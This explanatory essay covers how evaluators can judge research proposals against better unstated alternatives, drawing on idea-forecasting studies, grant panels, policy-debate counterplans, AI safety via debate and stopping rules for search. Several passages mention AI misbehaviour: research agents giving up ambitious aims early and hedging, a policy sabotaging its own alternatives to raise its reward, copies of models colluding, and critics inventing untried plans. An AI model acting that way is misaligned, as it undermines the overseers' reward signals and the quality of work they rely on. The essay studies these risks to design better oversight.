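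In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by their score on one benchmark. Each pair concerns a single benchmark, so a method can win one comparison and lose another, a difference that a majority vote across benchmarks hides.

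After training to name the winner of each pair, the small model Qwen3-8B improved its accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. The trained Qwen3-8B was right for 70.9% of the pairs with the closest scores and about 85% of those with wider gaps.

Rewording the winning idea made little difference to the trained models' answers, and they usually picked the same idea when the order of the two was reversed. But on the easiest pairs, most of them favoured newer ideas. Mule and colleagues think this may be because newer ideas often are better. The main test also mixes older and newer papers, some of which may have been in Qwen3-8B's original training data, though its poor score before further training suggests that it could not recall the results unaided.

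The models did much worse outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the version that had scored 77.1% got 45.7%, and the best version got 49.1%.

Whether 49.1% is better than guessing depends on what kind of guessing. Both studies show a model each pair in both orders and count an answer as right only if it picks the winner both times. Three judges who know nothing would get different scores:

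- one who guesses afresh each time scores 25%
- one who always picks the first idea scores 0%
- one who has a firm but uninformed opinion about every pair scores 50%.

Mule and colleagues put chance accuracy at 25%, while Wen and colleagues put it at about 50%. A model that gives the same answer in both orders for 85% of pairs, and is right on half of those by guessing, would score 42.5%, not far below 49.1%. By the same reasoning, the untrained models that scored about 52% in the earlier study may have done better than guessing. A model that was consistent on only 80% of pairs would need to be right on 65% of those to score 52%.

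Mule and colleagues also tried to train their models to explain their predictions, by rewarding correct predictions that came with an explanation. One version stopped producing explanations partway through training and, after the researchers penalised short answers, repeated the same few sentences. A second often gave recency as the reason an idea was better, although the descriptions had no dates. A third produced coherent explanations and was right 71.4% of the time, but those explanations may not reflect how it made its predictions.

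### Was the goal worth pursuing?

In both collections, the two ideas in each pair share a goal and a benchmark. For the charity, this would be like choosing between two designs for Programme A, say one worth 3 and the other 4. Choosing by coin toss would give 3.5 on average, and following a predictor that is right 77% of the time would give 3.77. Choosing Programme B instead of the better design would add 8, but neither collection includes a choice like this, because A and B have different goals.

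Training a predictor to choose between programmes with different goals would require results from many such programmes, all measured on one scale of value. Leaderboards don't provide that scale, because scores on a translation benchmark and a mathematics benchmark don't show which problem deserved the year's work. The pairs also leave out ideas that researchers abandoned without publishing and, like any comparison, ideas that nobody proposed.

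The label also doesn't reflect the resources each method uses. A method that performs slightly better than the alternative but needs ten times the computation is still labelled the better idea.

### How ratings change once the work is done

Proposals for different goals can at least be rated on the same scale. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such ratings predict the quality of the completed research. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas.

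For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Experts had proposed 19 of the ideas and the AI had proposed 24. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each person's preferred topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

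| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored 0.79 points higher overall than the experts' ideas before they were carried out, and 0.56 points lower afterwards. The final gap could be due to chance when each idea is treated as one data point, but the AI's scores clearly fell more than the experts' on all four ratings.

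The ratings were also poor at predicting which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after it was carried out was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the AI's (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none). With so few ideas, the true correlations could be about 0.4 higher or lower. Reviewers may therefore have some ability to predict results, but probably not much for ideas of this kind.

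Part of the reason is that proposal reviewers had to assume the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that otherwise there might be no paper. Reviewers of the finished work could see whether the method had beaten simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

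Some of the problems were defects that a careful reader could have found in the proposal. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others planned to have experts or native speakers judge the results, which reviewers had found exciting, but the people doing the work used automatic judging instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. Other ideas turned out to work no better than an ordinary prompt, which checking the proposals for errors would not have revealed.

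So a comparison of proposals can be wrong in a consistent direction, and adding reviewers would not correct it. If a developer had rewarded a policy for winning such comparisons, training would have favoured the AI's ideas, which were no better than the experts' and possibly worse. The agent's model is now old, and all the ideas were about prompting, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current models or in other fields.

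### What funding panels can tell apart

Funding panels routinely rank proposals with different goals, and their members often share opinions before settling on a score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, studied the effect of this sharing in two real grant competitions at a university, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. After evaluators scored a proposal, the researchers showed them other scores and randomly varied whether these were higher or lower than their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also focused more on finding weaknesses.

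Sharing scores among reviewers puts proposals that divide opinion at a disadvantage. Suppose two reviewers give an ambitious plan 4 and 8, an average of 6, and both give a safer plan 5.8. After they see each other's scores, the first reviewer might go up to 5 and the second down to 6. The ambitious plan now averages 5.5 and loses, although the reviewers have learned nothing new about it except each other's opinion. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores can lead panels to put avoiding failure ahead of achieving success. Manso recommends the opposite, which is to tolerate early failure.

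Researchers dispute whether panel scores predict results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2008. Among these, a score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they controlled for the applicant's record and institution. This suggests that panels see something in a proposal beyond the applicant's reputation.

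Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They found that among the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, the scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones. They argued that this is the range that matters when a funder can pay for only about one application in ten.

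Both findings can be true. Suppose scores and results have a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals. If both follow a bell curve, the correlation within the top-scoring fifth is only about 0.26, because those proposals differ much less in score. A panel can therefore be fairly good at rejecting weak proposals and still have trouble choosing among strong ones, which is what it must do to identify the better of two sound programmes.

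Neither analysis could include the proposals the panels rejected, because nobody had funded them. Data on funded grants therefore cannot show whether panels regularly turn down the most valuable programmes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value, since a paper can be cited often just because many people work on its topic.

Judging finished work is hard too. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These reviewers could examine completed experiments, which a panel reading proposals cannot do.

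### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew more than a typical conference reviewer. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review what the agent wrote. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they had a good idea of what research on it could produce.

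One task was to find out whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, with little help beyond a fix for a software fault. The reviewers liked the literature searches and a few minor findings, but scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

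The reviewers' reasons included defects and lack of worth. The detector paper tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The personality paper used traits that looked hand-picked and a measure that might be circular. Both papers were hard to read and over the page limit. The reviewers gave each paper 2 out of 4 for significance and found that the detector paper added little to earlier work.

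These papers therefore can't show how reviewers would treat a paper whose only fault was that something better was possible. But the two kinds of reason are connected. Claiming only that the few signals tested had failed would fix the detector paper's main defect, though this correct claim would hardly be worth publishing.

The agents did make repairs of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better approach. One human reviewer wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." This resembles the shift from ambitious to hedged plans under a defect-only reward, but it came from criticism during a project rather than from training.

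The AI reviewers had found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but they listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites related evidence that language models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews.

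The agents may well have been able to run better programmes. The experts thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like the experts' own early ideas. But both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that could not have been conclusive, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Spending more might not have helped on its own. In a second attempt at the detector question, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole of the same budget in just over two days and produced a paper with similar faults.

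Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But bias is probably not the main explanation for the rejections, because the agents' own reviewer had also rejected the papers.

### When nobody can run the experiment

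All the research discussed so far produced results that someone could eventually measure. In an essay on using AI to automate alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people can evaluate them.

Carlsmith uses the term "number go up" for work in which progress is measured by a single figure, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The leaderboard pairs are examples. Ordinary science is less clear-cut, since people have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. But they can test their interpretations with further experiments, and sometimes with mathematical proof. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work.

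The third kind is *conceptual research*, which evaluators can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because they have no experiments or proofs to rely on at the time. His examples outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. Within alignment research, he includes descriptions of how an AI system could become dangerous, overall safety strategies, and early proposals for supervising AI, including the paper by Leike and colleagues on recursive reward modelling.

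Some conceptual questions can become experimental ones. Researchers can now test some ideas about supervision that were purely theoretical when first proposed. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental part of alignment research first, and use it to improve how people evaluate the conceptual part. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on ways of helping people judge work that they can't judge alone. He is cautiously optimistic about this, but notes that such experiments are harder to run on questions like those in philosophy, where people disagree about which answers are good.

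His categories describe how people evaluate research, but choosing a programme can be harder than evaluating its results. Programme A is ordinary science, and anyone can check its measurements once it is finished. When choosing, however, the charity must rely on argument alone, much as it would in conceptual research, unless it has records of how similar programmes turned out.

For conceptual research even those records are missing, so nobody can train a predictor on past winners as Wen and colleagues did. A reviewer can check a specific claim, such as that a safety strategy overlooks a particular danger, much more easily than a claim that nothing important is missing.

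## How can the missing alternative be brought before the evaluator?

A reviewer can't confirm that nothing better than Programme A exists, but she can compare A with Programme B once somebody describes B to her. The simplest option is to have the critic that already checks the proposal for errors come up with B.

### A critic that has to name something better

The critic's instructions would change from "find a flaw" to "write a better plan for the same task and budget, or say that you have none". The evaluator would then compare the two plans.

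Saunders and colleagues trained their models on a similar task called *direct refinement*, in which the model sees a question and an answer and writes a better answer without first naming a flaw. Only the larger models improved their answers this way. In the critique task, by contrast, the model had to name a flaw even when the answer was perfect.

A critic will learn to name valuable alternatives only if its reward depends on their value. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that comes close to this. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer revises it five times in response to each. A judge model compares every revision with the original, in both orders. Each critique's reward is the share of comparisons that its revisions win, with ties counting as half.

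For a critic based on Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, this training raised the revisions' score on new questions from 70.8% to 81.1%, as judged by GPT-4. Training the same critic on which critiques a judge model preferred raised the score only to 72.3%, so it helped to reward critiques for their results instead of their appearance. But the model that wrote the original answer also wrote each alternative, by revising that answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a critic can find a Programme B.

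The reward also counts how often a revision wins, regardless of by how much. Suppose a critic can suggest a clearer timetable, which always makes the plan 0.1 better. It can also suggest Programme B, which the policy writes up properly 70% of the time, for a gain of 9, and bungles 30% of the time, for a loss of 1. Under a reward for wins, the timetable earns 1 and Programme B earns 0.7. Under a reward for the average change in value, the timetable earns 0.1 and Programme B earns

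0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) does reward the size of the improvement, and gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. If a revision raises a score from s₀ to s₁, where 1 is the maximum, the critic earns approximately

ln[(1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁)]

Raising a plan's score from 0.1 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.06, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.69, about twelve times as much. This gives the critic a reason to keep working on plans that are already good. But the formula works only if the score has a known maximum. If a score of 1 means "no defects", Programme A already scores 1, and the critic can earn nothing by naming Programme B.

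A critic that names no alternative may have failed to find one, so the lack of a suggestion is weak evidence that the plan is the best available. A critic may also name a plan that the charity couldn't carry out, or one that doesn't compete with Programme A.

### When does another plan count against this one?

Participants in policy debate, a contest between school or university teams, have argued about this for decades. One team proposes a plan, and the other may answer with a *counterplan*, a different plan that it claims is better. The 3NR's *Digging Into The Debate Theory Archives* (2021) reprints a 1987 chapter by debate coach Tim Hynes on when a counterplan is a reason to reject the plan.

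The simplest case is when nobody could carry out both. Otherwise, most judges ask whether the counterplan alone would be better than the two together. If B and C stand for benefits and costs, and the letters a and c for the plan and the counterplan, the test is

(Ba − Ca) + (Bc − Cc) < (Bc − Cc)

The counterplan's terms cancel, which leaves Ba < Ca. The formula therefore works only if the plan's costs include any harm it does to the counterplan. The charity can afford only one programme, so funding A brings a benefit of 3 but loses the 12 that B is worth. If it could afford both, funding A would not harm B, and B would be no reason to reject A. Hynes notes that debaters often miss this and claim victory because their counterplan would have an enormous benefit, such as feeding millions of people, even when both plans could be carried out.

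NFHS's *Counterplans in Policy Debate* gives an example in which doing both is best. One team wants to replace old water pipes, the other wants the states to pay for filters at the tap, and the first team answers that pipes and filters together would make the water safer than either would alone. A critic who proposes an alternative to an output should likewise have to show that combining the two would not be better.

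It is hard to show that two proposals compete for money. Hynes cites an objection that governments can usually find another source of funds, so a $20 billion health programme rarely rules out a $20 billion weapons programme. He also describes counterplans that include a clause forbidding the plan, which most judges disdain. A critic could create competition just as artificially by padding its alternative until it used the whole budget.

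The alternative must also be open to whoever is making the choice. Victory Briefs' *agent counterplans do not compete* argues against counterplans in which somebody else acts, because opportunity cost makes sense only for options open to the same decision-maker. "The government should develop a cheaper test" doesn't help the charity decide how to spend its own money. Doing nothing should remain an option. According to University of Georgia's *Theory of Intrinsicness*, if leaving things as they are would be best, a judge shouldn't have to adopt a plan just because someone offered a counterplan.

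Some AI systems already have a component dedicated to finding alternatives. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes DeepDebater, in which one agent writes counterplans while others look for the plan's disadvantages or rebut its arguments. However, DeepDebater is designed to win debates in front of AI judges rather than to find the best policy.

### Debate between two proposals

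An alternative can have its own defects, and someone has to look for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI agents through zero-sum debates, in which they argue in short turns and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" contains no error. Someone asks where to go on holiday, and the first agent, Alice, suggests Alaska. A judge who hears only this can't tell whether there is a better answer. The second agent, Bob, then suggests Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can be sure of winning only by opening with the best one, because otherwise Bob can name a better one.

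Alice may then reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may answer that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice thus searches Bob's alternative for defects, whereas no one does this for a critic's alternative unless someone arranges it.

Suppose Alice opens a debate by proposing Alaska, and her opponent counters with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best of the three. Irving and colleagues explain that Bali was enough to show that Alaska was the wrong answer. This rule suits training because it teaches Alice to open with Hawaii next time. But a charity that has to choose a plan this year would want to hear about a better one even if it came up late, so it should add every plan mentioned in the debate to the candidate set.

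Bob earns the same for naming a slightly better alternative as for naming a much better one. This doesn't matter with perfect play, but it does when the judge can make mistakes. She might prefer a programme worth 4 to Programme A 95% of the time, because its advantage is obvious, but prefer Programme B to Programme A only 80% of the time. If so, Bob does better to name the programme worth 4.

Recent debate training mostly uses a narrower contest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), judges of mathematics debates are told that Alice wins if her final answer is correct and Bob wins if it is not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also has one model propose an answer and another criticise it. Rules like these suit questions with one right answer, but they would give Bob no honest way to win against Programme A.

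Theoretical work has a similar gap. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of an AI agent carrying out an open-ended research project, but its protocol tests whether claims in the finished paper are true. One debater, Alice, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, either disputes one of them or objects that the whole claim would collapse if very few of them were wrong.

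Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support an assumption, and that a majority would be enough. If the assumption lacks a majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he will catch her with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

"This plan is the best of 100" is different because it divides into 99 claims of the form "it beats this rival", and it is false if any of them is false. If Bob doesn't know which rival is better, a random check finds it one time in 99. The protocol lets him reject such a claim as too sensitive, but that would also count against a plan that really was the best. If he already knows about Programme B, he can go straight to the claim about it. The protocol's random checks therefore seem to help little in finding an alternative that nobody has thought of.

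There is less evidence on questions without a right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. The judge also picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of its debates, whichever model defended it, so its prior opinion probably mattered a lot.

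Nobody can say how often those verdicts were right, but a contest between proposals would have the same problems. The rival plan usually comes second, so a judge biased towards the second argument would favour it. Having both sides write at the same time and swapping the order of their arguments, as Carro and colleagues did in a second version, removes that advantage.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same group (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) later tested questions that do have right answers. People chose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one adviser argue for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due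 to chance.

This supports giving a human evaluator an advocate for each plan, but only indirectly, because choosing the true statement about supersonic aircraft is a different task from judging which research programme is worth more.

### Independent search

Critics and debaters have seen the plan under review, so the alternatives they suggest may resemble it. An evaluator can instead ask several sources to write plans from the original task alone, then compare the results.

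Suppose 2% of the plans that such sources write are much better than the rest. The chance that 50 independent plans include at least one of these is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

It takes 149 plans to raise the chance to 95%.

But plans from one model are seldom independent. Suppose one model in ten has learned enough blood chemistry to propose a cheaper test, and does so 20% of the time, while the other nine never do. The average rate is still 2%, but the chance of success now depends on which models produce the 50 plans.

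| Source of the 50 plans | Chance of at least one much better plan |
|---|---|
| One plan from each of 50 models | 64% |
| Ten plans from each of five models | 37% |
| Fifty plans from one model | 10% |

Different prompts, reading lists or human teams can serve the same purpose if they lead to different ideas. Models from different companies may be less independent than they appear, because they learned from much of the same text.

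The evaluator also has to decide when to stop. Economists study this as the *Pandora's box* problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best prize. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies it to repeated sampling from a language model. If X is the value of the next plan and c is the cost of obtaining and checking it, the threshold τ is the value at which the expected gain equals the cost:

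average of max(X − τ, 0) = c

The evaluator stops once her best plan is worth at least τ.

Suppose her best plan so far is worth 5, 2% of further plans would be worth 12, and the rest would be worth 5 or less. The expected gain from one more plan is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14. If a plan costs 0.05, she should continue. On average, she will need 50 more plans to find one worth 12, which will cost 2.5 in total for a gain of 7. If a plan costs 0.2, she should stop.

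Stopping this way takes fewer plans on average than fixing the number in advance. When the plans' values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the formulas in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) imply that the rule needs an average of five plans to do as well as the best of nine.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know how good the next plan is likely to be. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate after each sample and continues while the expected gain exceeds the cost. Greater uncertainty favours continuing, because the next sample might be much better than the ones so far. But repeated failure lowers the expected gain. In the blood-chemistry example, the chance that a given model is the one in ten starts at 10%. After ten ordinary plans from it, the chance falls to 1.2%, and the expected gain from an eleventh drops from 0.14 to under 0.02. The expected gain from a model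 she hasn't tried is still 0.14, so she should switch.

Sources can also differ in cost. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a rule that stops the search when no remaining candidate's expected improvement is worth the cost of evaluating it. Suppose a specialist team charges 0.3 for a plan and has a 10% chance of finding one worth 12. The expected gain is 0.7, so the team is worth asking. But each success costs 3 on average from specialist teams and 2.5 from untried models, so it is better to ask the models first.

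Such a search is too expensive to run on every output in a training run. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a forum post about the cost of supervising AI, suggests that the best way to train powerful models may involve far fewer and far more expensive judgements than developers use today. If so, developers could run a real search on a small sample of outputs. The post's author adds in the comments that an overseer needs to know how good an answer is, but doesn't need to know the best one. That would be enough to value Programme A at 3, but not to calculate its shortfall.

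### Reference solutions and upper bounds

Sometimes an expert has already solved the task, and the evaluator can add that solution to the candidate set, as the GSO benchmark does with faster code. The solution's defects are usually known because people have used it. But the policy must have been able to produce something like it. The evaluator should also judge a plan by its value, not its resemblance to the expert's solution, or she will mark down one that works differently but is just as good.

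An upper bound on quality helps an evaluator decide when to stop looking for alternatives. If the best plan so far is worth 5 and no plan can be worth more than 5.5, another plan can add at most 0.5. However promising its source, it isn't worth getting if the resources needed to get it are worth more than that. Research programmes rarely have such bounds, but finished programmes with similar budgets may serve as references.

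### A reward relative to the best known alternative

Developers could use any of these methods to calculate a reward for the policy itself:

reward = value of the output − value of the best alternative known

This is the shortfall with its sign reversed, measured against the alternatives that someone has found. Programme A earns 3 − 12 = −9 if the evaluator knows about Programme B, but 3 − 2 = +1 if the best alternative she knows of is worth 2.

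The baseline rises as people find better plans. A policy that discovers a programme worth 15 earns +3 the first time, but if that programme then becomes the baseline, proposing it again earns 0. Mixing old and new rewards for the same task would therefore give the policy conflicting rewards for the same plan. To avoid this, developers can hold the baseline fixed during each round of training and recalculate earlier rewards whenever it changes.

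The reward for declining the task also matters. Suppose declining gets 0 and a plan gets its value minus a baseline of 12. A policy that can write a plan worth 10 gets −2 for writing it, so it learns to decline. Declining should instead get the value of doing nothing minus the baseline, which is −12 here because doing nothing is worth 0.

If the policy supplies its own alternatives, it can raise its reward by making them bad. A separate critic, rewarded for strong alternatives, has the opposite incentive. That protection fails if the two models cooperate, which is a real possibility when they are copies of each other.

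Even an accurate baseline can't teach the policy a plan that it never writes. Suppose the policy writes three plans worth 3, 4 and 5, and a critic supplies Programme B, which is worth 12. Subtracting B's value gives rewards of −9, −8 and −7. Methods such as GRPO then subtract the group's average, which leaves −1, 0 and +1, the same values as without B. The evaluator can now measure how much the charity loses by not choosing B, but the update still favours the plan worth 5.

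For the same reason, comparing the policy's answers can't reveal advice that it withholds from all of them. Developers have to bring the better plan into training. They could train the policy to imitate Programme B, or show it the critic's suggestion and reward the plan it then writes. Adding B to the group would also work in principle, because it raises the average value from 4 to 6 and leaves all three of the policy's own plans below average, but the update would need an adjustment because the policy didn't write B.

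### Untried plans look better than they are

Critics, debaters and independent sources offer plans that nobody has carried out, and a plan's defects often appear only once the work begins. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, overall ratings of ideas fell after researchers carried them out, especially for the AI's ideas. A critic can exploit this by inventing alternatives that it never has to carry out.

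Searching widely adds another bias. Suppose 50 plans are all worth exactly 4, but the evaluator's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will have an estimate of about 8.5 on average. It would seem about twice as good as the rest only because she overestimated it the most.

The standard correction pulls each estimate towards the average of similar plans. If that average is m, the true values have a standard deviation of s and the errors have a standard deviation of e, the corrected value is

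m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

Suppose m is 4, and s and e are both 2. An untried plan with an estimate of 12 is worth 8 on average. A rival plan has an estimate of 9, but the team has already run a pilot study of it, so its e is only 0.5 and its corrected value is 8.7. The untried plan is therefore probably slightly worse, even though its estimate is 3 points higher.

If neither plan has been tried, the same correction applies to both estimates, and the plan that looked better still looks better. The correction therefore doesn't justify rejecting every new idea in favour of the proposal under review.

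### When the judge can't assess either plan

A judge who understands neither plan might as well toss a coin, and adding alternatives can then do harm. Suppose 20% of the plans a critic names are worth 9 more than the current one and 80% are worth 3 less. If the judge makes the right choice with probability q, the average gain from letting her switch is

0.2 × q × 9 − 0.8 × (1 − q) × 3 = 4.2q − 2.4

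On average, the charity loses 0.3 at q = 0.5, breaks even at about q = 0.57, and gains 0.75 at q = 0.75. A charity that doubts its reviewers should therefore limit its critics to alternatives the critics have good reason to recommend, since it can't trust the reviewers to filter out the bad ones.

Debate might raise a judge's accuracy, but Carro and colleagues cite a recent finding that, when the debaters have no private information, it helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. For research programmes, it isn't clear that any debater is much better at this, so a second advocate may make the judge more confident without making her more accurate.

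### A worked evaluation

Suppose the charity receives the proposal for Programme A again. The charity's reviewer and a critic find no defects, and the reviewer estimates its value at 3. Earlier proposals to the charity turned out to be worth 4 on average, and both their true values and the reviewers' errors had a standard deviation of 2. The corrected value of Programme A is therefore 3.5.

She first looks for a reference. The charity once funded a programme that cost the same and replaced a different test with a cheaper one. That programme proved to be worth 9. The charity can't fund it again, but it shows that a budget of this size can buy much more than 3.5.

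She then looks for an upper bound. Hospitals spend $2 million a year on the standard blood test, or $20 million over ten years. If the charity counts one point for every $250,000 saved, a free replacement that was certain to work would be worth 80 points, which is far too loose a bound to end the search.

Next, she asks the critic for a better plan that the same team could carry out for the same money. The critic names Programme B. The team confirms that it has someone who could develop the new test, and the charity can't afford both programmes. The reviewer estimates B's value at 12, which the correction reduces to 8.

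Finally, she asks five sources that have seen neither proposal for four plans each. She deducts 0.05 points per plan, or 1 point in total. Two sources propose versions of Programme B, which suggests that the idea is fairly easy to think of, though not that it is good. The best of the other plans has an estimate of 9, or 6.5 after correction. She guesses that another plan has a 1% chance of beating Programme B by 4 points. The expected gain of 0.04 is less than the 0.05 she would deduct for another plan, so she stops and recommends Programme B.

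On these figures, Programme A has a shortfall of 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, half of what the uncorrected estimates implied. If the charity counts the point it spent on the search, the shortfall is 3.5.

The 1% is a guess, and the chance of finding something better elsewhere could be much higher if the five sources all overlook the same options. The correction assumes that Programme B resembles the charity's earlier programmes, but an attempt to develop a new test may not resemble them. Even after funding B, it will be hard to tell whether 8 was a good estimate.
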